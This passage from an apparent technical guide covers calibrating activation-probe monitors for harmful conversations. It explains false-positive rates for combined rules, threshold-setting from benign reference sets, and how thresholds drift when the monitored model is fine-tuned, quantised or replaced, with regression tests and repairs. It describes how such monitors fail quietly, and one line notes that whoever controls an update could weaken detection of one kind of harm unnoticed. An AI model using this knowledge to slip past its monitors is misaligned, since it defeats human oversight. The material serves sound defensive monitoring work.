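Joining two conditions with AND reduces false positives most when their errors fall in different conversations. The combined false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that trigger the first condition, multiplied by the share of those that also trigger the second. Multiplying the two conditions' individual false positive rates gives the same answer only if the errors are independent.

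Suppose a detector wrongly reports each of two elements in 1 per cent of harmless conversations.

| How the errors are related | Both elements (AND) | Either element (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same conversation | 0% | 2% |
| Independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.69% |
| Always in the same conversations | 1% | 1% |

A moderate correlation between a rule's elements raises the false alerts from AND from 100 to 3,100 in a million conversations, while the rate for OR changes little. Harmless texts such as the charity newsletter, which satisfies both elements of the phishing rule, make such correlations likely. A team therefore has to measure an AND rule's false-positive rate on whole conversations instead of calculating it from the rates of its elements.

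The false alert rate also depends on the window in which a rule's elements must appear together. Suppose a rule requires two elements, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of a false detection in each of a conversation's 2,000 segments, with all errors independent. Each element is then falsely detected somewhere in 18 per cent of conversations, and both are falsely detected in 3.3 per cent. If the rule requires both in the same segment, the rate falls to 0.002 per cent. In a million conversations, this reduces false alerts from about 33,000 to about 20.

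The narrow window would also miss real violations, because only 54 per cent of the dialogues Rozenfeld and colleagues analysed had tokens with more than one active element. A window of a few paragraphs may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody has published a comparison of window lengths for GAVEL's rules.

A collection of rules flags a conversation if any one of its rules does. Fifty rules that each flag 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations can together flag up to 5 per cent. A team should therefore set a false-positive limit for the whole collection and divide it among the rules.

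Sending a rule's alerts to a second detector works like AND, since both must flag a conversation. Suppose it reviews the 9,999 false and 90 true alerts from the rule with a 1 per cent false-positive rate. If it confirms 1 per cent of the false alerts and 90 per cent of the true ones, about 100 false and 81 true alerts remain. The second detector's 1 per cent error rate must be measured on conversations the first rule flagged, which are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones.

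### Setting a threshold from harmless examples

A benign reference set is a stored collection of harmless conversations for setting and rechecking a threshold. The team runs each conversation through the monitored model, scores it exactly as the live rule would, and sorts the scores. For a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it places the threshold where about 1 per cent of the scores lie above it. Setting the threshold this way requires no harmful examples, although the team still needs some to find out what the rule catches.

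With 1,000 conversations, a threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate depends on about ten scores. If the team uses the tenth-highest score, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent, or 5,000 to 17,000 false alerts on a million conversations. A threshold for a 0.1 per cent rate would depend on the single highest score, and 1,000 conversations are too few to set one for 0.01 per cent.

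Statistical methods can choose a threshold that allows for this uncertainty, but their guarantees differ in strength. Conformal risk control limits the average rate over many repetitions of the procedure. With a 1 per cent limit and 1,000 examples, it permits a threshold at the tenth-highest score, but the true rate would exceed 1 per cent in nearly half of the repetitions.

Gao's method gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is within the limit. He traces it to Neyman–Pearson classification, a statistical approach that caps one kind of error and then reduces the other as far as possible. For m harmless examples and a limit α, the method uses the r-th highest score as the threshold, where r is the largest number for which:

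P(at most r − 1 of m examples exceed the limit's true cut-off) ≤ 0.05

Each example exceeds that cut-off with probability α, so this is a binomial calculation. The table applies both methods to a 1 per cent limit. The rule fires only on scores strictly above the threshold.

| Harmless conversations | Threshold for a 1% average | Threshold for 95% confidence | Average true rate at the 95% threshold |
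|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | None possible | – |
| 300 | 3rd highest | Highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 84th highest | 0.84% |

With few examples, the stronger guarantee raises the threshold, so the rule probably catches fewer harmful cases. With more examples, the team can use more of its false-alarm allowance. The guarantee covers one rule at a time, so among 50 rules set this way, two or three might still exceed their limits.

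Both guarantees assume that the examples are independent and come from the same population as live traffic. A reference set full of hard negatives may give a much higher threshold than ordinary traffic requires.

Mislabelled examples can also distort a strict threshold. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 that is treated as harmless contains about ten harmful ones. A threshold set to flag 0.01 per cent of that sample depends on about ten of the highest scores, and most of these may come from the harmful conversations. The threshold would then be high enough to miss similar conversations in use. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring examples and remove any that are harmful. Removing harmless examples because they score high would make the threshold too low.

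### What locked thresholds did on new data

Gao set thresholds for 95 per cent confidence, locked them, and then applied them to test data. The table shows his main activation monitors.

| Task | Harmless cases used | 5% limit: false alarms | 5% limit: detected | 10% limit: false alarms | 10% limit: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Predicting a refusal | 372 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
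| Agents that read planted instructions | 100 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Web agents | 23 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

On the first two tasks, the thresholds produced well under the allowed rate of false alarms, especially for high-stakes messages. The 18.7 per cent rate on planted instructions came from 14 false alarms in 75 cases. Gao calculated that if the test cases had come from the same population as the reference cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 per cent. The populations therefore probably differed, and adding more examples from the reference population wouldn't have fixed that.

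A false-positive rate can also be acceptable on average but high in one group. At the 5 per cent limit, a text-based monitor in the same experiment raised two false alarms, a rate of 2.7 per cent across all cases. Both came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat tool, where the rate was 14 per cent. Two alarms are too few for a reliable estimate, but a team can check for this pattern by reporting false-positive rates for each product or type of task.

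Gao also tried training a refusal probe to rank cases well only at false-positive rates below 10 per cent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the locked 10 per cent threshold it caught 81 per cent of refusals instead of 78, with fewer false alarms. Choosing between the two probes by AUROC would therefore have meant picking the one that performed worse at that threshold. However, a version designed for the 5 per cent limit did much worse than the original, and Gao had already seen the test results when he tried both versions. These results support comparing probes at the intended threshold more strongly than they support the training method.

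### Moving a rule to a new domain

A probe can rank cases well in a new domain even when its old threshold no longer gives the intended false positive rate. Sadhu and colleagues fitted their compliance vector and its threshold in each of 20 areas of regulation, then applied them in every other area. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, and it was at least 0.79 in all 380 combinations. But thresholds set for a 5 per cent false positive rate gave a median rate of 7 per cent in the new area, and in the worst twentieth of combinations the rate was at least 26 to 31 per cent.

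Scores can rank every harmful case above every harmless one within each area, yet a threshold set in one area can fail in another. Suppose harmless cases in one area score 1 to 5 and harmful cases score 6 to 10, while every score in a second area is 4 points higher. A threshold of 5.5 works perfectly in the first area but flags most of the harmless cases in the second. A model update can shift scores in a similar way.

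Some of the variation in Sadhu and colleagues' results may be noise, since their test sets contained only 16 to 100 pairs per area. However, the text monitors they tested had a similar problem. At its original threshold, Qwen3Guard scored 0.158 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Changing only the threshold, using ten pairs of examples from the target data, raised the score to 0.804. A team adopting someone else's rule can therefore keep the direction or weights if they rank its own cases well, but it needs its own reference set for each domain. Each set must contain far more than ten pairs to establish a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

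### Weighing false alarms against misses

A fixed limit on false positives doesn't account for how much harm each missed case does. Google's team instead chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of the error rates on its validation sets. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a hard negative. One more percentage point of false positives on a set of ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten more points of misses on an attack set.

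These weights apply to rates, so what they imply about individual cases depends on the base rate. With one ordinary set and one attack set, the implied cost of a missed attack, measured in false alarms, is:

(1 − p) / p × 5 / 50

With these weights, a miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms if one request in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100 if one in 1,000 is. A team that copies the weights without knowing its base rate doesn't know how many false alarms it is treating as equal to one miss.

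The team first gave misses a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. The table shows a 20-head version of the rolling-means probe under both weightings. The weights affected the choice of training run as well as the threshold.

| Error rate | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 4.0% | 8.7% |
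| Short attacks missed | 17.6% | 11.4% |
| Long attacks missed | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 41.3% | 32.1% |

In a million short requests containing 100 attacks, the heavier weight would catch about six more attacks and raise about 3,900 more false alarms, which is roughly 600 false alarms for each extra attack caught. That may be acceptable if an automated second check handles the alerts, but not if people have to read them all.

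The number of test sets of each kind also affects the balance. Applying the weights once to each of the nine published error rates gives a weighted error of 4.2 per cent for the selected probe, but the paper reports 2.64 per cent. The team may have counted some kinds of traffic more than once, so anyone reusing the method should state the weight of every test set.

The team's automated search for probe designs scored each design by its largest weighted error instead of its average, so good results on one kind of input couldn't make up for a failure on another, such as long attacks. The team also tried strict limits on false positives, but found the results confusing because a tiny change in the false positive rate could move a probe from passing to failing. A strict limit is still useful for a live service because people can read only so many alerts.

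A team can work out the highest acceptable false-positive rate from its review capacity. If analysts can review 200 false alerts a day from a million conversations, the rate must be no higher than 0.02 per cent. By Gao's method, the team needs about 15,000 independent harmless conversations to set a threshold that meets this limit with 95 per cent confidence. If the rule then misses too many harmful cases, the team needs a better detector, a narrower scope or a second automated check.

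Simply capping the number of alerts is riskier. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replays alerts from intrusion detectors under different caps. On one dataset, four of the five detectors flagged both records of an attack, but a cap of ten alerts discarded them because earlier alerts had filled the queue. A higher cap kept both records. On another dataset, a cap of five alerts missed both attack campaigns and a cap of ten kept them. These individual cases show that a cap can hide an attack the detector has found, but not how often this happens.

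## Regression tests when the monitored model changes

A threshold that gives a manageable number of false alerts on one version of a model can give a very different number on the next. Software engineers rerun regression tests after each change to catch this kind of problem and confirm that everything still works. For an activation rule, the change is usually in the model, while the rule's weights and threshold stay the same.

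A frozen probe can fail in two ways after an update. It may rank harmful cases above harmless ones less reliably, which lowers its AUROC. Or it may rank them as well as before, but with scores that have drifted across the threshold, so the rule fires far too often or hardly at all. Duan measured the first failure, and Shire and Kim (2026) measured the second in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

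### How often updates lower a probe's AUROC

Duan's linear probes covered four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The data set for the last property mixes dangerous requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. The probes ran on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and read activations from six layers at the last token of each prompt. At each layer, Duan trained five probes per property on different subsets of at most 1,000 examples.

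Duan then tested twelve updates. Five used different kinds of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on called an adapter. Three adapters taught general instruction-following, safe refusals and the removal of personal information from text, respectively. Duan tested each in two forms, as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The last update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantised model.

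A cell is one combination of model, property, update, layer and subset. Three kinds of quantised model were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 or NF4 format | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
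| Separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the loss comes from the new weights and hardly depends on how a team serves them. The QLoRA row shows the most damage, but it covers only a safety adapter, while the two rows above it average over three adapters, so it's impossible to tell from the table how much of the extra damage comes from quantisation.

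The 2,520 cells provide less evidence than 2,520 independent measurements would, because they come from 84 combinations of model, property and update, each measured with 30 related probes.

The property being monitored mattered nearly as much as the type of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cells for personal information, 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for refusals. These figures include quantisation, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Duan's totals imply that fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 82 to 86 per cent of the personal-information cells.

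One adapter had retrained how the model handles personal information, which may partly explain why the probes for personal information were fragile. But the safety adapters retrained refusals without much harm to the refusal probes. The personal information probes also started from a lower median AUROC, 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the refusal probes.

The apparent robustness of refusal probes did not hold in a similar experiment. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes probes trained on the same set of refusal prompts. After fine-tuning on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.08 on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Duan used, and by 0.08 to 0.10 on its 3-billion-parameter version. Quantisation lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 on the smaller model and by almost nothing on the larger one.

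*NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that quantising a 32-billion-parameter model caused little trouble, but instruction-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy at most layers. Quantisation is therefore the safer update, though a small model still needs checking afterwards.

### Evidence that the signal moved

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1 per cent of the lost AUROC. This suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the information the probes use. A mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, fitted without labels, also made the old probes work again, while mappings fitted to mismatched pairs made them worse. Both results fit the earlier two-dimensional example of swapped coordinates.

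Shire and Kim found the same on other models. Retraining their probes after an update typically gave an AUROC within 0.01 of the original.

In Duan's results, three safety adapters trained from different random starts gave median losses within 0.024 of each other, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain the damage. Across only 12 cells, probes that read the model's reply lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt, so rules that read replies may need retesting most.

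### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained statistical models to predict the change in AUROC before anyone tests the updated model. Their inputs were the type of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes. For comparison, Duan used lookup tables that gave the average change in similar cells.

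The scores below are rank correlations. A score of 1 means the predicted order of damage matches the real order exactly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The learned predictor helped most with unfamiliar updates and least with an unfamiliar model, where it had only one other model to learn from. With only basic inputs such as the type of update, the property and the layer, it reached a correlation of 0.67. Adding all its other inputs raised that to 0.70. A team that could retest only 30 per cent of its cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by choosing cells by predicted risk than by using the alternatives Duan tried.

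A team with only a few rules has little use for this kind of prediction. Training the predictor would take hundreds of past results, whereas running the stored prompts through the new model once produces the activations for every probe. Prediction is more useful for deciding where to collect new labelled examples, because labelling takes people's time. Duan also treats it as a way to order the tests, not replace them.

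### The threshold can fail while the ranking holds

Duan recorded detection at fixed false-positive rates of 1 and 5 per cent, which doesn't show what happens when a team keeps its old threshold. Shire and Kim tested this by training linear probes for harmful prompts, setting each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and applying the probes and thresholds unchanged to the updated model.

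They covered 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters, two of them also on a second data set, for a total of 18 cells. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in one. The table shows seven of the 18 cells. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant.

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
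|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
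| OLMo-2-7B, first to second stage of chat training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. (The ratio is 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim averaged it over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.) On a million harmless conversations, that would raise the number of false alerts from about 10,000 to about 151,000. In the last row, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the rule caught half as many harmful prompts. Analysts would notice the jump in false alerts within hours, but the drop in detections would look like a week with fewer harmful prompts.

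AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cells. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the probes met either criterion.

The first Mistral result probably overstates the effect on a typical service. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first group of updates, which all started with a base model. In that group, Shire and Kim gave every model plain text, without the formatting that chat models normally receive. In a second group of nine updates, mostly between models that already had assistant training, two cells at least doubled and one fell. For the two that doubled, the text around the user's message had also changed, so the new weights may not be the only cause. Among the six updates in this group that did not change the input text, only the second Mistral update moved the rate by a factor of two or more. A team replacing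 one chat model with another should rely more on the second group, though nine updates are too few to estimate how often the problem occurs.

Even a small update to the monitored model can raise the false-positive rate well above its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on safety data, and the rate at the worst-affected layer reached 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions took it to 1.6 times the target. Longer training did not make the problem worse. Each result comes from one training run, but an adapter's small size or short training is a weak reason to skip the regression test.

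Shire and Kim could not explain why AUROC fell less for their fine-tuned models than for Duan's. Probe design may be part of the reason. Duan's probes read a single token at fixed layers and were trained on about 600 examples. Shire and Kim's probes averaged over many tokens, were trained on 3,200 examples and read the layer that had worked best on the old model. At other layers, their probes lost up to 0.106 AUROC, and up to 0.157 with a default setting that regularized the weights less.

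### Why AUROC misses the change

If an update adds a constant c to every score, the scores stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change, as in the earlier example of a rule moved to a new domain. But the rule can fire on different cases. With a threshold of T, a case that scored s on the old model now triggers the rule when s + c ≥ T, or s ≥ T − c. Keeping the threshold at T therefore has the same effect as lowering it by c on the old model.

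A model update that shifts scores changes the false positive rate most, in relative terms, at strict thresholds. For example, if harmless scores follow a normal distribution and an update raises all of them by one standard deviation, the false positive rate grows by a larger factor at a strict threshold than at a loose one.

| Old false-positive rate | New false-positive rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
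| 5% | 26% | 5 times |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9 times |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 times |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 times |

A busy service may need a rate near the bottom of this table, where an update can do the most damage. Shire and Kim's measurements follow the same pattern over the range they cover. The first Mistral update multiplied the rate by 17.4 at a 1 per cent threshold and by 5.2 at 5 per cent. Six of the 11 cells with large changes at 1 per cent still had them at 5 per cent, so a looser threshold needs retesting too.

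Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. To test whether shift and spread together explain the damage, Shire and Kim moved and stretched the old harmless scores until their mean and standard deviation matched the new ones, then counted how many crossed the threshold. For the second group of updates, they recorded their predictions before seeing any test scores. Across 63 cells at several layers, the calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5 per cent of cells, against 73 per cent using the shift alone. Most of those cells had barely moved. Including the spread made a larger difference among the 22 that had, where the figures were 77 and 41 per cent.

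### A check that needs no new labels

The same idea gives a quick check after an update. A team runs its benign reference set through the new model, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, and estimates the false-positive rate at the old threshold T:

estimated rate = Q((T − μ) / σ)

Here Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The check divides the new estimate by the old one and raises a flag if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

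Suppose the harmless scores had a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 before an update. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold that flags one per cent of harmless scores is −6 + 2.326 × 1.5, or about −2.51. After the update, the mean is −5.4 and the standard deviation is 1.7.

| What changes | Mean | Standard deviation | (T − μ) / σ | Estimated rate |
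|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| Mean only | −5.4 | 1.5 | 1.93 | 2.7% |
| Spread only | −6 | 1.7 | 2.05 | 2.0% |
| Both | −5.4 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 4.5% |

The estimated false-positive rate is about 4.5 times the old one, so the check raises a flag. In a million harmless conversations, the rule would produce about 45,000 false alerts instead of 10,000.

Shire and Kim compared this check with three others across 156 combinations of update, data set and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its real false-positive rate, measured on separate prompts, had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

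| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Counting stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| General test for any change in the scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| AUROC down by at least 0.05, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 0% |

About two-thirds of these cases were damaged. If only one update in ten caused damage, half of the estimated-rate check's flags would be false, but each false flag would require only a closer look. The check was weakest on Qwen2.5-7B, where few layers were damaged and it caught about a third of them.

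Counting the prompts above the threshold is more direct but needs many of them. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning formula for security detectors, whose scores shift in a similar way when a team retrains them. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, a team needs about this many independent harmless examples:

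n = 4 / (r²p)

Estimating a rate of 1 per cent to within 50 per cent of its true value requires 1,600 examples, and estimating it to within 25 per cent requires 6,400. Estimating a rate of 0.01 per cent with the same relative precision requires 100 times as many.

The estimated-rate check uses every score instead of the few above the threshold, so it can work with a smaller set, but it assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. After the updates, the highest harmless scores were more extreme than a normal distribution predicts in eight of nine cells. Dividing the new estimate by the old one cancels some of the error at a 1 per cent threshold, but nobody has tested the check at 0.01 per cent, where the estimate depends much more on the shape of the tail.

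### Comparing activations instead of alarms

Comparing the old and new activations directly can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones, although it looks like a simpler test. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral-7B weights on V100 and A100 graphics processors to check whether hardware could explain their results. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, yet the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3 per cent of its value at every layer, and AUROC by less than 0.00002. A test requiring identical activations would have failed this harmless change. The result also makes hardware an unlikely cause of the large shifts, although they ran this control on only one model.

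The opposite error happened with the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B. The two models' activations scored at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer on a standard measure of overall similarity, but the false-positive rate tripled.

Comparing directions has the same weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) moved probes for unsafe prompts from four base models to eight successors. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the original data set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe responds only to movement along its own weights, so much of a rotation can leave its score unchanged.

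A very close match is also hard to interpret. *Cosine similarity* is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) explains that a value such as 0.996 means little unless you know how closely two estimates of the same direction would agree, given the number of examples used to make them.

Probe directions may still roughly indicate which updates deserve the most suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions from three later training stages of the Olmo models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 and 0.83 with the two base models. Shire and Kim's false-positive rates show a similar pattern. They rose almost sixfold between OLMo-2's base model and its first stage of chat training, but changed by at most 22 per cent in four later steps of OLMo-2 and a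 related model family.

### Which prompts and tokens to test

The average false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts can hide a problem with hard negatives, which are safe prompts that sound dangerous. When Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the false-positive rate on the main test data rose by only 17 per cent, but the probe flagged more than twice as many hard negatives. Tsatsos found a similar rise on models distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning. The original probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of hard negatives on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. The rates are high even on the base models because Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold.

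The result also depends on which tokens the probe reads. When the chat model was updated from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that averaged over the user's message flagged 2.3 times as many harmless prompts as before. A probe at the same layer that read the last token of the formatted prompt flagged half as many as before, so the two rules would have needed opposite corrections.

In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and chat models with little loss when applied to the text itself, but only partly when applied at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. A regression test has to use the same tokens, formatting and layer as the live rule.

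### An ordered test list

The list below arranges these findings in the order a team would use them. Nobody has tested the list as a whole, and the triggers for templates and tokenisers are partly inferred, because the published updates changed the weights at the same time. A chat template is the fixed formatting around each message. System text is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and a tokeniser is the program that divides text into tokens.

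| Change | Evidence | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 cells | All |
| Adapter, separate or merged | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cells | All |
| Chat template or system text | Two of three updates that changed them doubled the rate | All |
| Tokeniser | One update with a new tokeniser left the rate almost the same | All |
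| Quantisation | Usually little effect, but a larger one on a small model | 1 to 3, then the rest if anything moves |
| Graphics processor | Almost no effect on the one model tested | 1 and 2 |

1. **Check the input.** Run a few stored prompts through the full live format and confirm that the probe reads the intended layer and tokens. A new template can put a formatting marker where the last word of the user's message used to be.
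2. **Rescore the benign reference set.** Count the share above the old threshold and compute the estimated rate. If the two disagree, add more harmless prompts before trusting either.
3. **Rescore the hard negatives.** Report them separately, so that a large set of easy prompts can't hide a rise.
4. **Rescore the labelled harmful examples.** Report the true-positive rate for each kind of harm. Someone who controls an update can weaken detection of one kind without disturbing the overall figures, so the team should keep some of these examples private.
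5. **Compute AUROC on the labelled examples.** If it is steady while the false-positive rate has moved, the threshold is the likely fault. If it has fallen, the probe itself needs attention.
6. **Run the whole rule on whole conversations.** For a rule that reads replies, generate new ones from the saved prompts with the updated model.

The last step matters most for rules that combine elements. If the false-positive rate of each of two elements rises from 1 to 4.5 per cent, and their errors are independent, the rate at which both are wrong together rises twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2 per cent. No published study has measured this on a composed rule.

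The team should set its limits before it sees the results, as with a first release. For regression tests, these limits start from the two studies' criteria.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate at least doubles, or alerts exceed what analysts can review | Block until the team has corrected the rule and repeated the tests |
| False-positive rate falls to half or less | Block until step 4 shows that detection has held up |
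| True-positive rate falls by 10 percentage points for any kind of harm | Block |
| AUROC falls by at least 0.05, or ends below 0.70 | Block |
| Too few examples to tell | Block if this rule is the only safeguard; otherwise release and collect more |

These numbers are conventions. Shire and Kim chose the factor of two after seeing their first scores, and a team whose analysts have no spare time may have to block a rise of 20 per cent. If the new model must be deployed before the rule is ready, a text monitor can temporarily replace the rule, provided the team has measured the monitor's error rates on the new model's output.

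## Repairing a rule after a model update

When a rule fails its regression tests, the team has four main ways to repair it. From least to most effort, these are setting a new threshold, re-estimating how the probe scales its inputs, mapping the new activations back to the old ones, and retraining the probe. The right choice depends mostly on whether the old probe still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones.

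### Re-setting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the team runs its reference set of harmless prompts through the new model and scores the activations with the old probe. It then moves the threshold until the intended share of those prompts scores above it. This takes one pass over the prompts and no new labels, but the team needs to have stored the prompt text as well as the old scores.

Shire and Kim tried this on the nine cells in their first group of updates, with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target with 1,000 stored harmless prompts, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times with 1,000 fresh ones from the same population. These figures are averages over many random divisions of the prompts, and a single re-set can land much further from the target. A team that wants 95 per cent confidence needs the stricter threshold it would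 use for a first release.

The repaired rule may catch fewer harmful prompts than the original. The table shows true-positive rates for the update from Mistral-7B's base model to its chat model, on two public prompt collections.

| Prompts | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, re-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

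The high detection rates in the middle column came with many more false alarms, so the fair comparison is between the first and last columns. AUROC had fallen by less than 0.006 on both collections, but detection at the strict threshold fell by 4 to 9 percentage points. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

Moving the threshold can't restore a lost ranking, because it leaves every score unchanged. In the earlier example of swapped coordinates, the three threats scored 7, 14 and 12 on the old concept vector after the update, and the harmless texts scored 7, 2 and 6. Lowering the threshold from 12 to 8 catches two threats instead of one. But the remaining threat and one harmless text both score 7, so only a new direction can separate them.

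The reference prompts must also resemble the traffic that the rule reads. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous 2026 submission, *The base case*, in which re-setting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, measured the error from such a mismatch. They set a threshold to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts from a collection about prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a model's input. The same threshold flagged 27 per cent of safe prompts that sound dangerous when the probe was trained on the model itself, and 31 per cent when the probe was carried over from another model.

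A team can reset the threshold using unlabelled live traffic instead of a reference set, but this weakens detection when misuse becomes more common. The team would find the share of traffic that the old threshold flagged on the old model, then choose a new threshold that flags the same share on the new one. This worked about as well as using stored prompts when 1 per cent of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5 per cent, harmful prompts filled the highest ranks and pushed the threshold up, and the true-positive rate on Aegis 2.0 fell to between 20 and 23 per cent.

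When a rule combines several elements, many sets of element thresholds can give the same overall false-positive rate. It is reasonable to adjust each element's threshold to restore its earlier false-positive rate and then measure the whole rule, since the update may also have changed how often the elements' errors coincide. Nobody has published a test of this procedure.

### Re-estimating the input scaling

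Many probes standardise each number in an activation before weighting it:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the training prompts. After an update, the team can recompute both from new activations and keep the probe's weights and threshold.

The prompts used to repair the rule need the same mix of harmful and harmless cases as the training set. Suppose a probe reads one number, subtracts its mean and fires when the result is above 1. Harmless prompts average 2 and harmful ones average 6, so the mean of a balanced training set is 4. An update then adds 3 to every activation.

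| Mean subtracted | Typical harmless score | Typical harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 4 | −2 | 2 |
| After the update, old mean: 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After the update, new balanced mean: 7 | −2 | 2 |
| After the update, new mean of harmless prompts only: 5 | 0 | 4 |

The balanced set restores the original scores, while the harmless set leaves all of them 2 points too high.

Shire and Kim's results follow this pattern. Rescaling on the balanced training prompts brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Rescaling on traffic that was 99 per cent harmless left it at 5 to 10 times the target on Aegis 2.0 and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix. This was worse than not repairing the rule in eight of the nine cells.

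Rescaling can alter the ranking slightly by changing how much each number in the vector counts, but it cannot move information between positions, as the swapped-coordinates example requires. It also needs the labelled training prompts, and a team that still has them can usually retrain the probe with little more effort.

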